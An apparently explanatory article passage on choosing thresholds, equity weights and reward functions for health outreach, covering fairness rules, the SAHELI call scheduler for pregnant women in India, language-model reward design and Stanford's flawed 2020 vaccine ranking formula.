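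The last person on the shortened list might have a 25% risk, but the programme hasn't judged a 20% risk too low for a call. Calling the other 100 flagged people would reach 20 who will be admitted and 80 who won't. If one useful call is worth nine unnecessary ones, this is equivalent to about 11 useful calls with no unnecessary ones, and the programme can weigh that against the cost of another nurse. If it instead describes everyone below 25% as "low risk", it presents a staff shortage as a medical judgment. Percentile cutoffs, like those researchers have used with the Veterans Affairs score, make this confusion more likely because they select the same share of patients however ill the population is.

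Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, measured how much limited staffing reduced the benefit of Stanford's advance care planning model. A palliative care nurse read the records of newly admitted patients and judged who should have a planning conversation. The researchers then simulated 5,000 days on the ward using 178 of these patients. The ward achieved just under half of the best possible benefit when staff had time for only one conversation a day. Time for five was enough to achieve nearly all of it, because few days had more than three or four suitable patients.

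Some patients also went home before a conversation could be completed. If conversations took an average of four days to complete, the ward achieved only 62.5% of the best possible benefit, even with no limit on their number. Following up after discharge, with success half the time, helped more than adding one conversation a day on the ward, whatever the starting number. These results depend on one nurse's judgement and on measuring benefit by money saved. The researchers estimated that an appropriate conversation saves $8,472 and an unnecessary one costs $3,324, which implies a threshold of 3,324/(3,324 + 8,472), or about 28%. They accept that the real purpose is to give patients the care they want, and placing a value on that could lead to a very different threshold.

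Raising a cutoff to match the staff available can also affect groups unequally. Pfohl and colleagues point out that if risk is distributed differently in two groups, the groups will probably lose different amounts of benefit even under the same cutoff. They recommend involving a wide range of people in deciding how to respond, because that decision can't be made by arithmetic.

### Should each patient have their own threshold?

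People disagree about how bad a needless procedure is. The article *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (Stanford HAI, 2022) describes an argument by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues against fixed thresholds in software that reads medical scans. Such software may recommend further tests whenever the chance of disease exceeds, say, 80%. Programmers often choose the threshold, and the doctor sees the recommendation but not the threshold or the probability. Yet some patients would do anything to avoid missing a cancer, while others mainly want to stay out of hospital.

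Creel and colleagues suggest a short questionnaire before the scan, which might ask whether a patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. The threshold could be 90% for someone who dislikes treatment and much lower for someone who fears a missed diagnosis. Software could apply these personal thresholds by itself, but patients in focus groups didn't want the doctor left out. The researchers therefore prefer software that shows the doctor the probability, so the doctor can consider the patient's wishes.

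Their argument is persuasive for a biopsy because the same person suffers from either mistake. A needless outreach call, however, uses a few minutes of the patient's time and takes a place on the list from somebody else. A patient who wants a call at a 1% risk is asking for nurse time that other people need more, so the threshold for getting on the list has to be a collective decision.

Setting thresholds by questionnaire would also be difficult in practice, because outreach is partly meant for people nobody has asked about their preferences. The programme would have to assume a threshold for everyone who didn't reply. Once a nurse has reached patients, their own values can have more influence, because they can choose which help to accept or ask for no further calls.

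Where personal thresholds vary, a single average for a model's net benefit can mislead. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) explains that such averages assume a person's threshold is unrelated to how well the model works for them. That assumption is unlikely to hold, because people who expect treatment to work well have reason to accept it at a lower risk. Comparing models at one threshold at a time is safer.

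### Equity weights and the break-even point

A threshold reflects the trade-off between useful and needless contacts, regardless of who receives them, whereas an equity weight counts gains to a worse-off group more heavily. In the example programme, if each admission averted in group C counts w times, calling group C scores 40w and calling group B scores 60, so group C comes first when w is above 1.5.

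This weight may be easier to judge as a trade. At 1.5, the programme would accept three more admissions in group B to avert two in group C. Someone who would accept four to avert the same two should call group C, and someone who would accept only two should call group B.

The break-even point is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and group C's estimate is the weakest because its records are sparse. If 1,000 calls averted 30 admissions in group C, the weight would have to exceed 2, compared with 1.2 if they averted 50. Measuring benefit in QALYs, as in the earlier comparison, could put group C first without any equity weight.

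In the example, a tiny change in the weight moves all 1,000 calls, because everyone within a group is alike. Suppose instead that a call lowers the risk by 8 percentage points for half of group B and 4 for the other half, and by 6 points for half of group C and 2 for the other half. The averages are still 6 and 4. Without an equity weight, the programme would call the half of each group that gains more, and would avert 70 admissions. It would make the same calls with any weight between about 0.7 and 4. A committee with detailed estimates may therefore not need to agree on an exact weight.

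A programme can also apply an equity weight by lowering the threshold for one group. If it normally accepts up to nine needless contacts for each useful one, its threshold is 10%. If it counts a useful contact double in a deprived area, it accepts up to 18 needless ones there, and the threshold falls to 1/19, or 5.3%.

### Counting who pays

Money spent on calls can't be spent on other care, and the people who lose that care may be in the group the programme is meant to help. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, a method from health economics, accounts for this. An ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis adds up the health a programme produces and subtracts the health the same money would have produced elsewhere. The distributional version does this separately for each social group, adds the result to the healthy life each group could already expect, and compares the overall distributions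 of healthy life.

Suppose the example programme is funded by closing a walk-in clinic in a deprived area, which causes 15 more admissions in group C. The break-even weight between calling group B and calling group C stays at 1.5, because the clinic closes either way. But if the calls go to group B, group C is worse off than it would be without the programme, and an analysis that counted only the effects of the calls would leave out this harm.

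Analysts can also use the method to derive weights from the size of the gap between groups. They often use a formula from the economist Anthony Atkinson in which one number, ε, measures how much people dislike inequality. A small gain to a group that can expect h years of healthy life has a weight proportional to 1/h^ε. If people in group B can expect 72 healthy years and people in group C 62, a gain in group C counts (72/62)^ε times as much as the same gain in group B. This ratio is 1.16 when ε is 1, 1.57 when ε is 3 and about 4.5 when ε is 10. It reaches the break-even point of 1.5 when ε is about 2.7.

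Weights calculated this way shrink as the gap between groups closes, whereas someone has to remember to lower a fixed weight. Choosing ε is still a value judgement, and a patients' group would probably find trading three admissions for two easier to discuss than a value of ε.

### Reserving places

A quota guarantees a group a minimum number of calls, however many extra admissions result. An equity weight sets how many extra admissions are acceptable, and the number of calls the group receives can vary.

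This matters when the estimates change. Suppose new data suggest that 100 calls to group C avert only one admission instead of four. A quota of 200 calls for group C would then lead to 10 more admissions a year, because the same calls would avert 12 in group B but only 2 in group C. With an equity weight of 2, the programme would make no calls to group C. That would be the right decision if the new estimate were accurate. But if the estimate came from gaps in the records, a quota would keep nurses in touch with people in group C, so the programme could discover the error. Quotas therefore seem most useful when the programme has little confidence in its estimates for a group.

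Demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires a model to select the same share of every group (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*). Under this rule, the example programme would make about 333 calls to each group and avert 40 admissions, the same as if it drew names at random.

### Equal error rates

Another well-known rule, "equalized odds", requires a model to have the same error rates in every group. The model must find the same share of the people who will be admitted, and wrongly flag the same share of those who won't. But a model can treat individuals with the same risk identically and still break this rule.

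Two hypothetical clinics, North and South, have 1,000 patients each. At North, 500 patients have a 25% risk of admission and 500 have a 5% risk. At South, 200 have a 25% risk and 800 have a 5% risk. With a threshold of 10%, the programme calls everyone at 25% risk and nobody else. It reaches 125 of the 150 people at North who will be admitted (83%), but only 50 of the 90 at South (56%). It can make these shares equal by also calling 500 of the lower-risk patients at South or by not calling about 167 of the higher-risk patients at North.

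| | One threshold of 10% | More calls at South | Fewer calls at North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total calls | 700 | 1,200 | 533 |
| Share of future admissions reached, North | 83% | 83% | 56% |
| Share of future admissions reached, South | 56% | 83% | 56% |
| Net benefit, North | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Net benefit, South | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.033 |

Dropping patients at North harms them and helps nobody at South, which philosophers call levelling down. The extra calls at South reach 25 more people who will be admitted and 475 who won't. That is 19 needless contacts for each useful one, and the programme has said it will accept nine. The calls would be justified only if a useful contact at South counted more than 19/9, or about 2.1, times as much as usual. A programme that believes this could adopt an equity weight of 2.2 and defend it openly. Even with the extra calls, the clinics don't satisfy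 equalized odds, because the programme would call 69% of the people at South who won't be admitted but 44% of those at North.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing net benefit between groups, out of concern about levelling down. The last two rows of the table make this comparison, which shows whether a change helps anyone. South's lower figure isn't necessarily unfair, since South has fewer people at high risk.

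### What fairness constraints cost in practice

Pfohl and colleagues tested the effect of equalizing error rates in models that predicted the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, using the insurance records of about 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They trained the models with a penalty for differences in error rates between groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex, and varied the penalty's strength. Small penalties did little harm and made the predicted risks slightly more accurate. Large penalties made error rates more equal but lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group.

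Most of this loss came from distorted risk estimates. Under a large penalty, the model's predictions clustered around the average, so it underestimated risk for high-risk people and overestimated it for low-risk people. Adjusting the cutoff for this distortion recovered most of the lost benefit, but error rates then differed between groups at least as much as they had without any penalty. The researchers also tried training methods meant to help the group for which the model performed worst. Once they had corrected the cutoffs, none of these methods gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data.

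The earlier study by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah found much the same across 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. Penalising differences between groups made the models perform worse within almost every group. The outcomes included deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days, so the problem isn't limited to heart disease.

These studies are good evidence against imposing equal error rates on a model that already predicts the right thing, but weaker evidence about call lists. The heart study assumed that the records measured the outcome equally well in every group and that no shortage of staff limited treatment. In outreach programmes, both assumptions are often false. About 82% of the study's patients also had less than ten years of follow-up and no recorded heart attack or stroke, so the researchers had to give extra weight to the people whose outcomes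 they knew.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend aiming for calibration within each group instead. A model is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk go on to have the event. The same threshold then represents the same risk in every group. This can require information that many people would rather leave out. In a diabetes screening example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, removing race and ethnicity from the model meant that nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would get screening likely to do them more harm than good.

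The new statin calculator leaves out race, which the old one included. Diao and colleagues found that, under the main threshold, the share of Black adults who take statins or should be offered them fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for all adults. Black Americans die of heart disease and strokes at higher rates than White Americans, and the larger drop could widen that gap, or it could be a correction if the old calculator had overestimated their risk. Comparing predictions with what later happens to Black patients would help to show which it is.

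Obermeyer and colleagues made an algorithm both fairer and more accurate by changing its label from spending to illness, if "accuracy" means predicting what the programme is meant to address. Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief on the 25-combination study, concludes that no technical fix for unfairness avoids a loss of accuracy, which is too strong under this definition. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) provides a statistical test of whether a candidate algorithm is both fairer and more accurate than the one in use. A hospital should look for such improvements before it debates equity weights, because they don't require it to give up one goal for another.

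## Writing the goals into a system that schedules outreach

A threshold or an equity weight determines which patients on a single list get a call. Many programmes draw up a new list every week, and this week's calls change who will need one next month. Software that plans calls over successive weeks maximises a reward function, so the programme has to write its goals into that function.

SAHELI (Hindi for "female friend") was one such system in India, and its developers published both its trials and their attempts to change its goals. It was used by the charity ARMMAN, which sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message of one or two minutes every week until the child's first birthday. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within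 three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening and to sort out practical problems, but there are far more women than the workers can call, so SAHELI chose which ones to phone. It went live in April 2022 and had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in the summer of 2025.

### Two states and a weekly limit

SAHELI treats the problem as a restless bandit, a term that comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler with a few coins must choose which of many machines' arms to pull. In SAHELI, each woman is an arm, and calling her is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

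Each week, the system classes a woman as listening if she stayed on the line for more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and as not listening otherwise. The programme chooses which women to call, and can make only a fixed number of calls a week. The reward is 1 for each woman who is listening and 0 for each woman who isn't, and the system is designed to maximise the total over time.

To plan the calls, the system needs four probabilities for each woman, because her chance of listening next week depends on whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call. No woman stays in the programme long enough to estimate all four from her records alone. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) therefore sorted 4,238 past participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and pooled the records within each cluster. It then used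 age, education, income and other registration details to match each new woman to a cluster.

In the simplest case, the scheduler plans only one week ahead. Suppose a call would raise one mother's chance of listening from 0.3 to 0.5 and another's from 0.6 to 0.7. SAHELI's reward gives both mothers' listening the same value, so calling the first adds 0.2 to the expected reward, calling the second adds 0.1, and the first mother should get the call. The second mother should get it only if her listening is worth more than twice as much as the first's. At three times the value, for example, calling her would add 0.3.

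### The Whittle index

Scheduling calls by looking only one week ahead can go badly wrong. Mate and colleagues distinguish women who miss messages now and then but return on their own from women who may never return once they stop. About 48% of the women in their trial had less than a one in five chance of returning in any given week without a call. The table compares two hypothetical mothers, neither of whom is currently listening.

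| | Mother who often returns | Mother who rarely returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of staying once she is listening, without a call | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weeks of listening gained next week | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weeks of listening gained in total | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Calling the second mother raises her chance of listening next week by less, but the effect lasts much longer. Her chance of listening in any week is 0.9 if she listened the week before and 0.1 if she didn't, so 0.8 of the gain carries over each week. The 0.2 gained next week becomes 0.16 the week after, then 0.128, and so on, for a total of 0.2/(1 − 0.8), or one full week. For the first mother, only a tenth of the gain carries over each week, so the total is 0.3/(1 − 0.1), or 0.33. In some of Mate and colleagues' simulations,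 a rule based only on the next week's gain did worse than calling women at random.

Computing the best plan for thousands of women is infeasible, because the number of possible combinations of states doubles with every woman added. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that considers each arm (here, each woman) separately. Imagine that the programme earns a bonus for every week in which it doesn't call a particular woman. A useful call is still worth making if the bonus is tiny, but not if it is huge. Her Whittle index is the bonus at which calling and not calling are equally good. Each week the system calculates every woman's index, and health workers call the women with the highest indices, up to the number of calls available.

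For a woman who isn't listening now, and who would need no further call once she was, the index works out as

W = βg(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − βd)

Here g is the amount by which a call raises her chance of listening next week, and d is the share of that gain that carries over from one week to the next. The rewards for listening and not listening are r₁ and r₀. The discount factor β sets how much a reward next week counts compared with one this week. With β at 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives the 0.33 and 1.0 in the table.

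The programme has to estimate g and d from its records, but it chooses the rewards and the discount factor. Doubling the gap between r₁ and r₀ for one woman doubles her index, so an equity weight is easy to include.

### What the trials found

Before SAHELI went live, Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups and followed them for seven weeks in 2021. ARMMAN made no extra calls to the first group, though women could still request one. It called women in the second group in the order they had enrolled, and women in the third group by their Whittle index. The second and third groups each received about 225 calls a week.

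To measure how far listening fell, the researchers compared the number of women listening each week with the number at the start, then added up the shortfalls. The group without extra calls lost 1,944 weeks of listening. The Whittle group lost 622 fewer, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044). If the calls had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Calling women in order reduced the loss by only 101 weeks, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74).

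The trial gives stronger evidence that well-chosen calls beat no calls than that the index beats a simple rule. The Whittle group lost 28% fewer weeks than the group called in order, but the difference wasn't significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.098). In the first week, every call in the Whittle group went to a woman who wasn't listening, whereas 36% of the calls made in order went to women who already were. A health worker with a spreadsheet could have avoided those wasted calls by skipping women who were already listening, but the trial didn't test that rule. The index may also have chosen well among the women who weren't listening. Of the non-listeners called in the first week, 31% in the Whittle group were listening by week seven, compared with 14% in the other group, though some of the women the index chose may have been more likely to return anyway.

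The 32% is a share of the decline in listening, and that decline is much smaller than total listening. About 225 calls a week for seven weeks comes to roughly 1,575 calls, so each call added about 0.4 weeks of listening on average. That may be worthwhile for a charity whose messages improve mothers' health, but it is a modest effect for a conversation with a trained health worker.

A second trial, which Verma and colleagues summarise, tested a new way to estimate the probabilities. The older version trained a model to predict listening as accurately as possible and then calculated the indices. The newer version, called decision-focused learning, trained the model on the quality of the call list. Errors that don't change who gets a call do no harm, so training can focus on the errors that change the list. The researchers assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups. For six weeks, health workers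 made 300 calls a week to each of two groups, one for each version, and none to the third. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening. The newer version prevented 560 of these losses, or about 31%, and the older version prevented 181, or 10%.

The older approach had prevented 32% in the first trial. With such a large difference between trials, another programme shouldn't expect any particular figure, even if it copies the method exactly.

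### From listening to health

Listening is a stand-in for health, so ARMMAN and the researchers also asked whether the calls changed what mothers did. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that enrolled 34,453 women in three batches and randomly assigned half of each batch to be eligible for calls. In the other half, the system identified the women it would have chosen, but nobody called them. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to completed 1,554 interviews a few months after the births.

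The main results come from the first two batches. Among women who had received a call, 30.6% were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of those who had not (p = 0.04). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The researchers describe both results as statistically significant, but the iron result does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The third batch showed no significant difference, which they attribute to women in that batch listening more from the start.

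Even the calcium result is fairly weak evidence. The survey had more than 20 questions, so on average about one would reach p = 0.05 by chance. The two groups also had different entry criteria. One included only women who had picked up the health worker's call, about 77% of those selected. The other included women the system would have selected, whether or not they would have picked up. Women who answer a stranger's call may have easier access to a phone or more interest in health advice, so the groups may have differed from the start. Everyone in the comparison did answer the survey call, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

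A third result seems to reflect how heavy the babies were rather than what their mothers knew. *Beyond Listenership* reports that mothers who received calls scored better on their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008), and interprets this as a sign of better knowledge. But 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight, and the follow-up question gave credit for any answer of 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, which is the usual cutoff for low birth weight. If the calls did reduce the number of underweight babies, that would matter more than anything else in the survey, but showing that would require a study designed to test it.

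An earlier survey, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024), reported that women understood key health topics better after such calls, though *Beyond Listenership* describes the survey's results as inconclusive. *Beyond Listenership* compared calls to women chosen by the Whittle index with no calls, so it can't show whether choosing women this way did more for their health than choosing them some other way.

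### One point for every mother

SAHELI's reward of 1 for listening and 0 otherwise makes a week of listening worth the same for every mother. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues interviewed ARMMAN's staff for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) and learned that the system was giving similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. The charity scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. Many of the calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. Staff considered these calls less valuable because these women have other sources of help.

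The software was working correctly. If a call would add 0.5 weeks of listening for a graduate with her own phone and 0.4 weeks for a woman who can't read and shares her husband's phone, the reward function ranks the graduate higher.

Other choices are not part of the reward. In the study of health behaviour, a woman was eligible for a call only if she had answered a message in the previous four weeks. This avoided calls to dead numbers but excluded anyone who had lost the use of a phone for a month. Each woman could also receive only one call, because ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening didn't change.

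The discount factor determines how much weight future listening gets. At 0.99, which Jain and colleagues used, listening ten weeks from now counts for 90% as much as listening today. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) used 0.9, which reduces that to 35%. Of the two invented mothers, the one who rarely returns scores about twice as high as the other with a factor of 0.9, down from three times. A charity that cares about the whole first year of a child's life has a reason to choose a high value.

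### Working backwards from the calls a manager wants

A manager may know that too many calls go to low-risk women but not what reward would fix it. Jain and colleagues built WHIRL, a system that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rewards that would produce the calls the manager wants. The manager does not have to answer the questionnaires that other methods use to find weights.

1. The manager looks at statistics on who received calls over the past ten weeks, broken down by risk score, income, education, language and so on.
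2. The manager says which group calls should move from and which group they should move to, for example from women with risk scores of 0 and 1 to women with scores of 2 and 3.
3. The system edits the record of past calls to match. It takes calls away from women in the first group and gives them to women in the second, whom it picks at random.
4. It looks for rewards that would have led to the edited record. Each woman has two rewards, one for listening and one for not listening, and all of them start at zero. The system calculates everyone's Whittle index, works out how likely those scores are to produce the edited calls, and adjusts the rewards to make them likelier. It does this about 30 times.
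5. It simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards and shows the manager how calls and listening would change in each group.
6. The manager either approves the new rewards or gives another instruction, and the process starts again.

The researchers tested WHIRL in a simulation using records of 2,127 women in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week. WHIRL moved many calls to high-risk women, who then listened to more messages, while lower-risk women listened to fewer.

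They also tried writing the rewards by hand. High-risk women kept rewards of 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, while low-risk women got 0.3 in both states. For low-risk women, r₁ − r₀ is then zero, so by the formula above their index is also zero and calls should go to high-risk women. Yet 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of a call, compared with only 7 under WHIRL.

The hand-written rewards treated all high-risk women alike, so the index still ranked them by how much a call would change their listening. The same responsive women could repeatedly reach the top of the list while hundreds of others never came near it, even though ten weeks at 71 calls a week was enough to phone each of the 597 women once. WHIRL learned from a record in which calls were spread at random across the high-risk group, and it could set a separate reward for each woman. If a call raises one woman's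 chance of listening by 0.2 and another's by 0.05, and the gains last equally long, WHIRL can rank them equally by making the second woman's reward four times as large.

Jain and colleagues present the hand-written result as unfair and WHIRL's as fairer. Many people would agree, but spreading the calls means that some go to women whose listening will barely change. The manager asked only for calls to move from one group to another. The preference for sharing them evenly within the new group came from step 3, when the system picked women at random. A manager who wanted to reach the most responsive high-risk women might prefer the hand-written version. The comparison also covers only one hand-written rule. A limit of one call per woman, like ARMMAN's, would probably have spread the calls too.

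The simulated gains in listening were mostly small. An instruction to favour less educated women who didn't own a phone increased calls to less educated women by 25% and their listening by 0.4%. Calls to women without their own phone rose by 54% and their listening by 1%. When the researchers told the system to favour women who respond strongly to calls, calls to those women rose by 260% and their listening by 11%.

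Sometimes the system did the opposite of what a manager had asked. In one test, it tracked whether each woman had listened in each of the past three weeks. The instruction was to move calls away from several groups, including women who had missed only the latest week, and towards women who had missed more. But calls to the women who had missed only the latest week went up, probably because another missed week would have put them in one of the states that the new rewards treated as bad. Calling them early was arguably sensible, but a manager might not expect it, so the simulation in step 5 is an important safeguard.

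Even with that safeguard, the manager approves the predicted results, not the rewards. The system uses 4,254 rewards for 2,127 women, and nobody chose any of them individually. The predictions also depend on how accurately the system estimates each woman's response to a call. All of these results come from simulations. Jain and colleagues did not deploy WHIRL and wanted to test it first with managers in different parts of India, whose instructions would probably differ.

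### Turning plain language into reward code

A written instruction can be more specific than "move calls from here to there", and a reward written as a line of code is easier to read than thousands of separate numbers. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to turn such instructions into reward functions. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of what the charity knows about each woman, such as her age, language and preferred time for calls. It then writes several reward functions as code. The system works out a calling policy for each one, simulates it and reports how the resulting listening is divided between groups. The model picks the reward function whose results best fit the instruction and uses it as an example when writing the next set.

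The researchers tested 16 instructions on ARMMAN's data. For each instruction, they wrote their own reward function to serve as the correct answer. They scored the model's reward function on a scale where 0 means no better than calling women at random and 1 means as good as their own. The model averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without the simulations and second attempts. SAHELI's original reward, which treats every mother alike, averaged 0.57. In simulation, the model followed the instructions much better than this original reward, which ignores them.

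A high score means that the model agreed with the researchers, which is not quite the same as following the instruction. In one example, the instruction was to keep prioritising everyone but focus slightly on the oldest mothers. The researchers' reward for a week of listening was 2.1 for the oldest group and 0.1 for everyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One of the model's versions used 1.2 and 1, which most people would probably say is closer to "slightly".

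The model performed poorly when an instruction was vague. For a task labelled "Technically Challenged", the researchers meant women who relied on a phone belonging to their husband or family. The first version of the model's code also favoured women who couldn't read and women who preferred evening calls. The second version favoured women who used their husband's phone and had joined through certain organisations. On average, only 6% of the characteristics in the final code for this task matched the researchers' choices.

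A model can turn even a clear instruction into the wrong code. *Balancing Act* gives an example in which the user asks for a focus on young mothers and the model's code refers to characteristic number 7. In the accompanying list, number 7 is women who finished sixth to ninth grade, while the age groups are numbers 0 to 4. This may be only a mistake in preparing the figure, but in a running system the same mistake would send calls to the wrong women without causing an error message. Someone should check each line of code against the list before the system uses it.

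Both studies used Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, and current models would probably make fewer coding mistakes. Even a better model can't determine which women a manager has in mind if the manager hasn't said. A system could prompt the manager to clarify, but the one Behari and colleagues tested did not. They tested it only in simulation and only with instructions in English.

### When instructions conflict

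An instruction to favour both low-income mothers and older mothers does not specify which group to prioritise when a call can help only one of them. In *Balancing Act*, the earlier system often handled such conflicts badly, sometimes choosing a reward function that strongly favoured one group and left the other worse off than before, even when another candidate function would have been better for both.

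The solution in *Balancing Act* is to have the language model write 20 candidate reward functions but not choose between them. A simulation scores each candidate separately on every part of the instruction, and a rule the user selected in advance determines the winner. The table shows which of several invented candidates would win under each of three such rules. Each score is the ratio of a group's listening to its level under the original reward, so 1.50 means a rise of 50%.

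| | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | **2.40** | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Candidate 2 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 2.37 | **1.40** | 1.12 |
| Candidate 3 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.30 | 1.32 | **1.15** |

The utilitarian rule picks the candidate with the largest sum of scores, which is candidate 1, although this choice leaves older mothers worse off. The egalitarian rule picks the candidate whose lower score is highest, which is candidate 3. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the candidate with the largest product of scores, which falls between the other two. These rules reflect familiar positions on how much weight to give the total gain and the worst off, and here a user has to choose one openly before seeing the results.

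The researchers tested 12 two-part instructions in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. Under the earlier system, whichever of the two favoured groups did worse ended up 5.3% below its original level on average. With the new method, it ended up 2.2% above that level under the utilitarian rule and 2.1% above under the egalitarian one. The two groups' combined gain was 21.5% under the utilitarian rule but only 11.5% under the egalitarian one. On average, the egalitarian rule therefore reduced the total benefit without helping the worse-served group, though it produced more even results in individual cases. One possible reason is that the system's scores and the final evaluation measured each group's benefit differently, so the candidate that scored best for the worse-served group may not have been the best for that group in the evaluation.

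Favouring one group can also affect people not mentioned in the instruction. When the earlier system prioritised low-income mothers, highly educated mothers listened less. Telling the language model to avoid such side effects hardly reduced them and wiped out the gain for the groups the user wanted to help. The new method scored side effects as a separate goal and cut them by about two-thirds, while the favoured groups still gained. Both systems reduced total listening, the earlier one by about 6% and the new one by about 4% when the total was one of its goals.

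The mothers' ages, incomes, education and usual listening patterns came from real records, but ARMMAN had made too few calls for the researchers to estimate reliably what effect a call has, so they simulated those effects. The percentages show that the selection method works better than leaving the choice to a language model, but they don't predict what would happen to mothers in India.

Simulating many candidates for every new instruction takes a lot of computation, and a charity may not be allowed to send sensitive data to a commercial model. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead trained an open model in advance on pairs of reward functions. Another language model labelled which function in each pair better fitted the instruction. These labels are unreliable because the labelling model can only estimate which calls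 each function would lead to.

Their method gives less influence to judgements that could go either way. Suppose the judge prefers the first function with probability q, and the model in training leans the same way. The method replaces q with

q − √(ρq(1 − q))

where ρ sets how cautious to be. If ρ is 0.04, a probability of 0.6 falls to about 0.5, so the model learns almost nothing from that pair. A probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.91. In simulations of ARMMAN's programme, the trained model did about as well as the system of Behari and colleagues, at a much lower cost for each new instruction.

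This caution makes sense when the judge is guessing. But Kim and colleagues also count human subjectivity as a source of noise, and in that case the method could hide a disagreement. Their example of an ambiguous goal is to "prioritize older individuals". If six in ten health workers take that to mean mothers over 30 and the rest mothers over 40, none of them has made a mistake, and the programme has to decide which age it means.

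## Disclosing, checking and revising the values in use

Even when everyone has agreed on the goal, label, weights and rewards, the finished system may miss the people the programme is meant to reach. Running the whole specification on last year's patients can reveal this before launch, when it is easiest to correct.

### A dry run on last year's patients

A dry run produces the list that nurses would have received and lets staff study it before anyone acts on it. It needs only data that the health service already holds:

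1. Take the records as they stood at the start of last year, leaving out anything staff learned later.
2. Run the full specification, including the threshold and the limit on calls, and save the list of names.
3. Count who is on the list and who is missing, by age, neighbourhood, language and ethnicity, and by how much recorded care people have.
4. Ask clinicians to name some patients whom the programme should certainly have called, then find out where each one ranked and why.
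5. Change one weight or limit at a time and see who joins or leaves the list.

The counts in step 3 have to divide people in several ways. Suppose the example programme reserves 200 calls for group C and gives the other 800 to group B. In group C, 300 people have no recent blood pressure reading, and the software treats a blank as a sign of low risk. A count by group looks fine because group C gets its 200 calls, but a count by missing data shows that none of the 300 gets a call, when about 60 would if blanks made no difference.

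WHIRL's simulation step gives managers a similar preview. A dry run shows which patients on the list the system would leave out, and that can be enough to reveal a serious mistake. It can't show whether the calls would have helped, because nobody made them, and it can't find people who were never on the list.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine, a university hospital group in California, faced such a mistake in December 2020. Its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine were too few for all its staff, so it used a formula to rank employees. A slide in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* shows that each employee received a score between 0 and 3.48, based on age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state guidelines. The age rule singled out people 65 and older or 25 and younger, according to Government Technology,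 and employees also received points based on infection figures for their jobs and departments.

Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that only seven of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents, who are doctors in training, made the list. That same week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care in case of a surge. Residents had no assigned "location" in the hospital's data, which gave them zero points, according to an email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Most would also have fallen between the two age bands. Administrators and others working from home ranked near the front, according to PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*.

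Stanford's goal was reasonable, as the California Department of Public Health's *Allocation Guidelines COVID-19 Vaccine Phase 1A* gave priority to health workers who risked direct exposure to the virus. Stanford estimated exposure partly from location, and its formula treated a blank location as no exposure. People had written the rules by hand, without machine learning, so checking them required no special tools. Sorting the 5,000 names by job title would have shown the fault in minutes.

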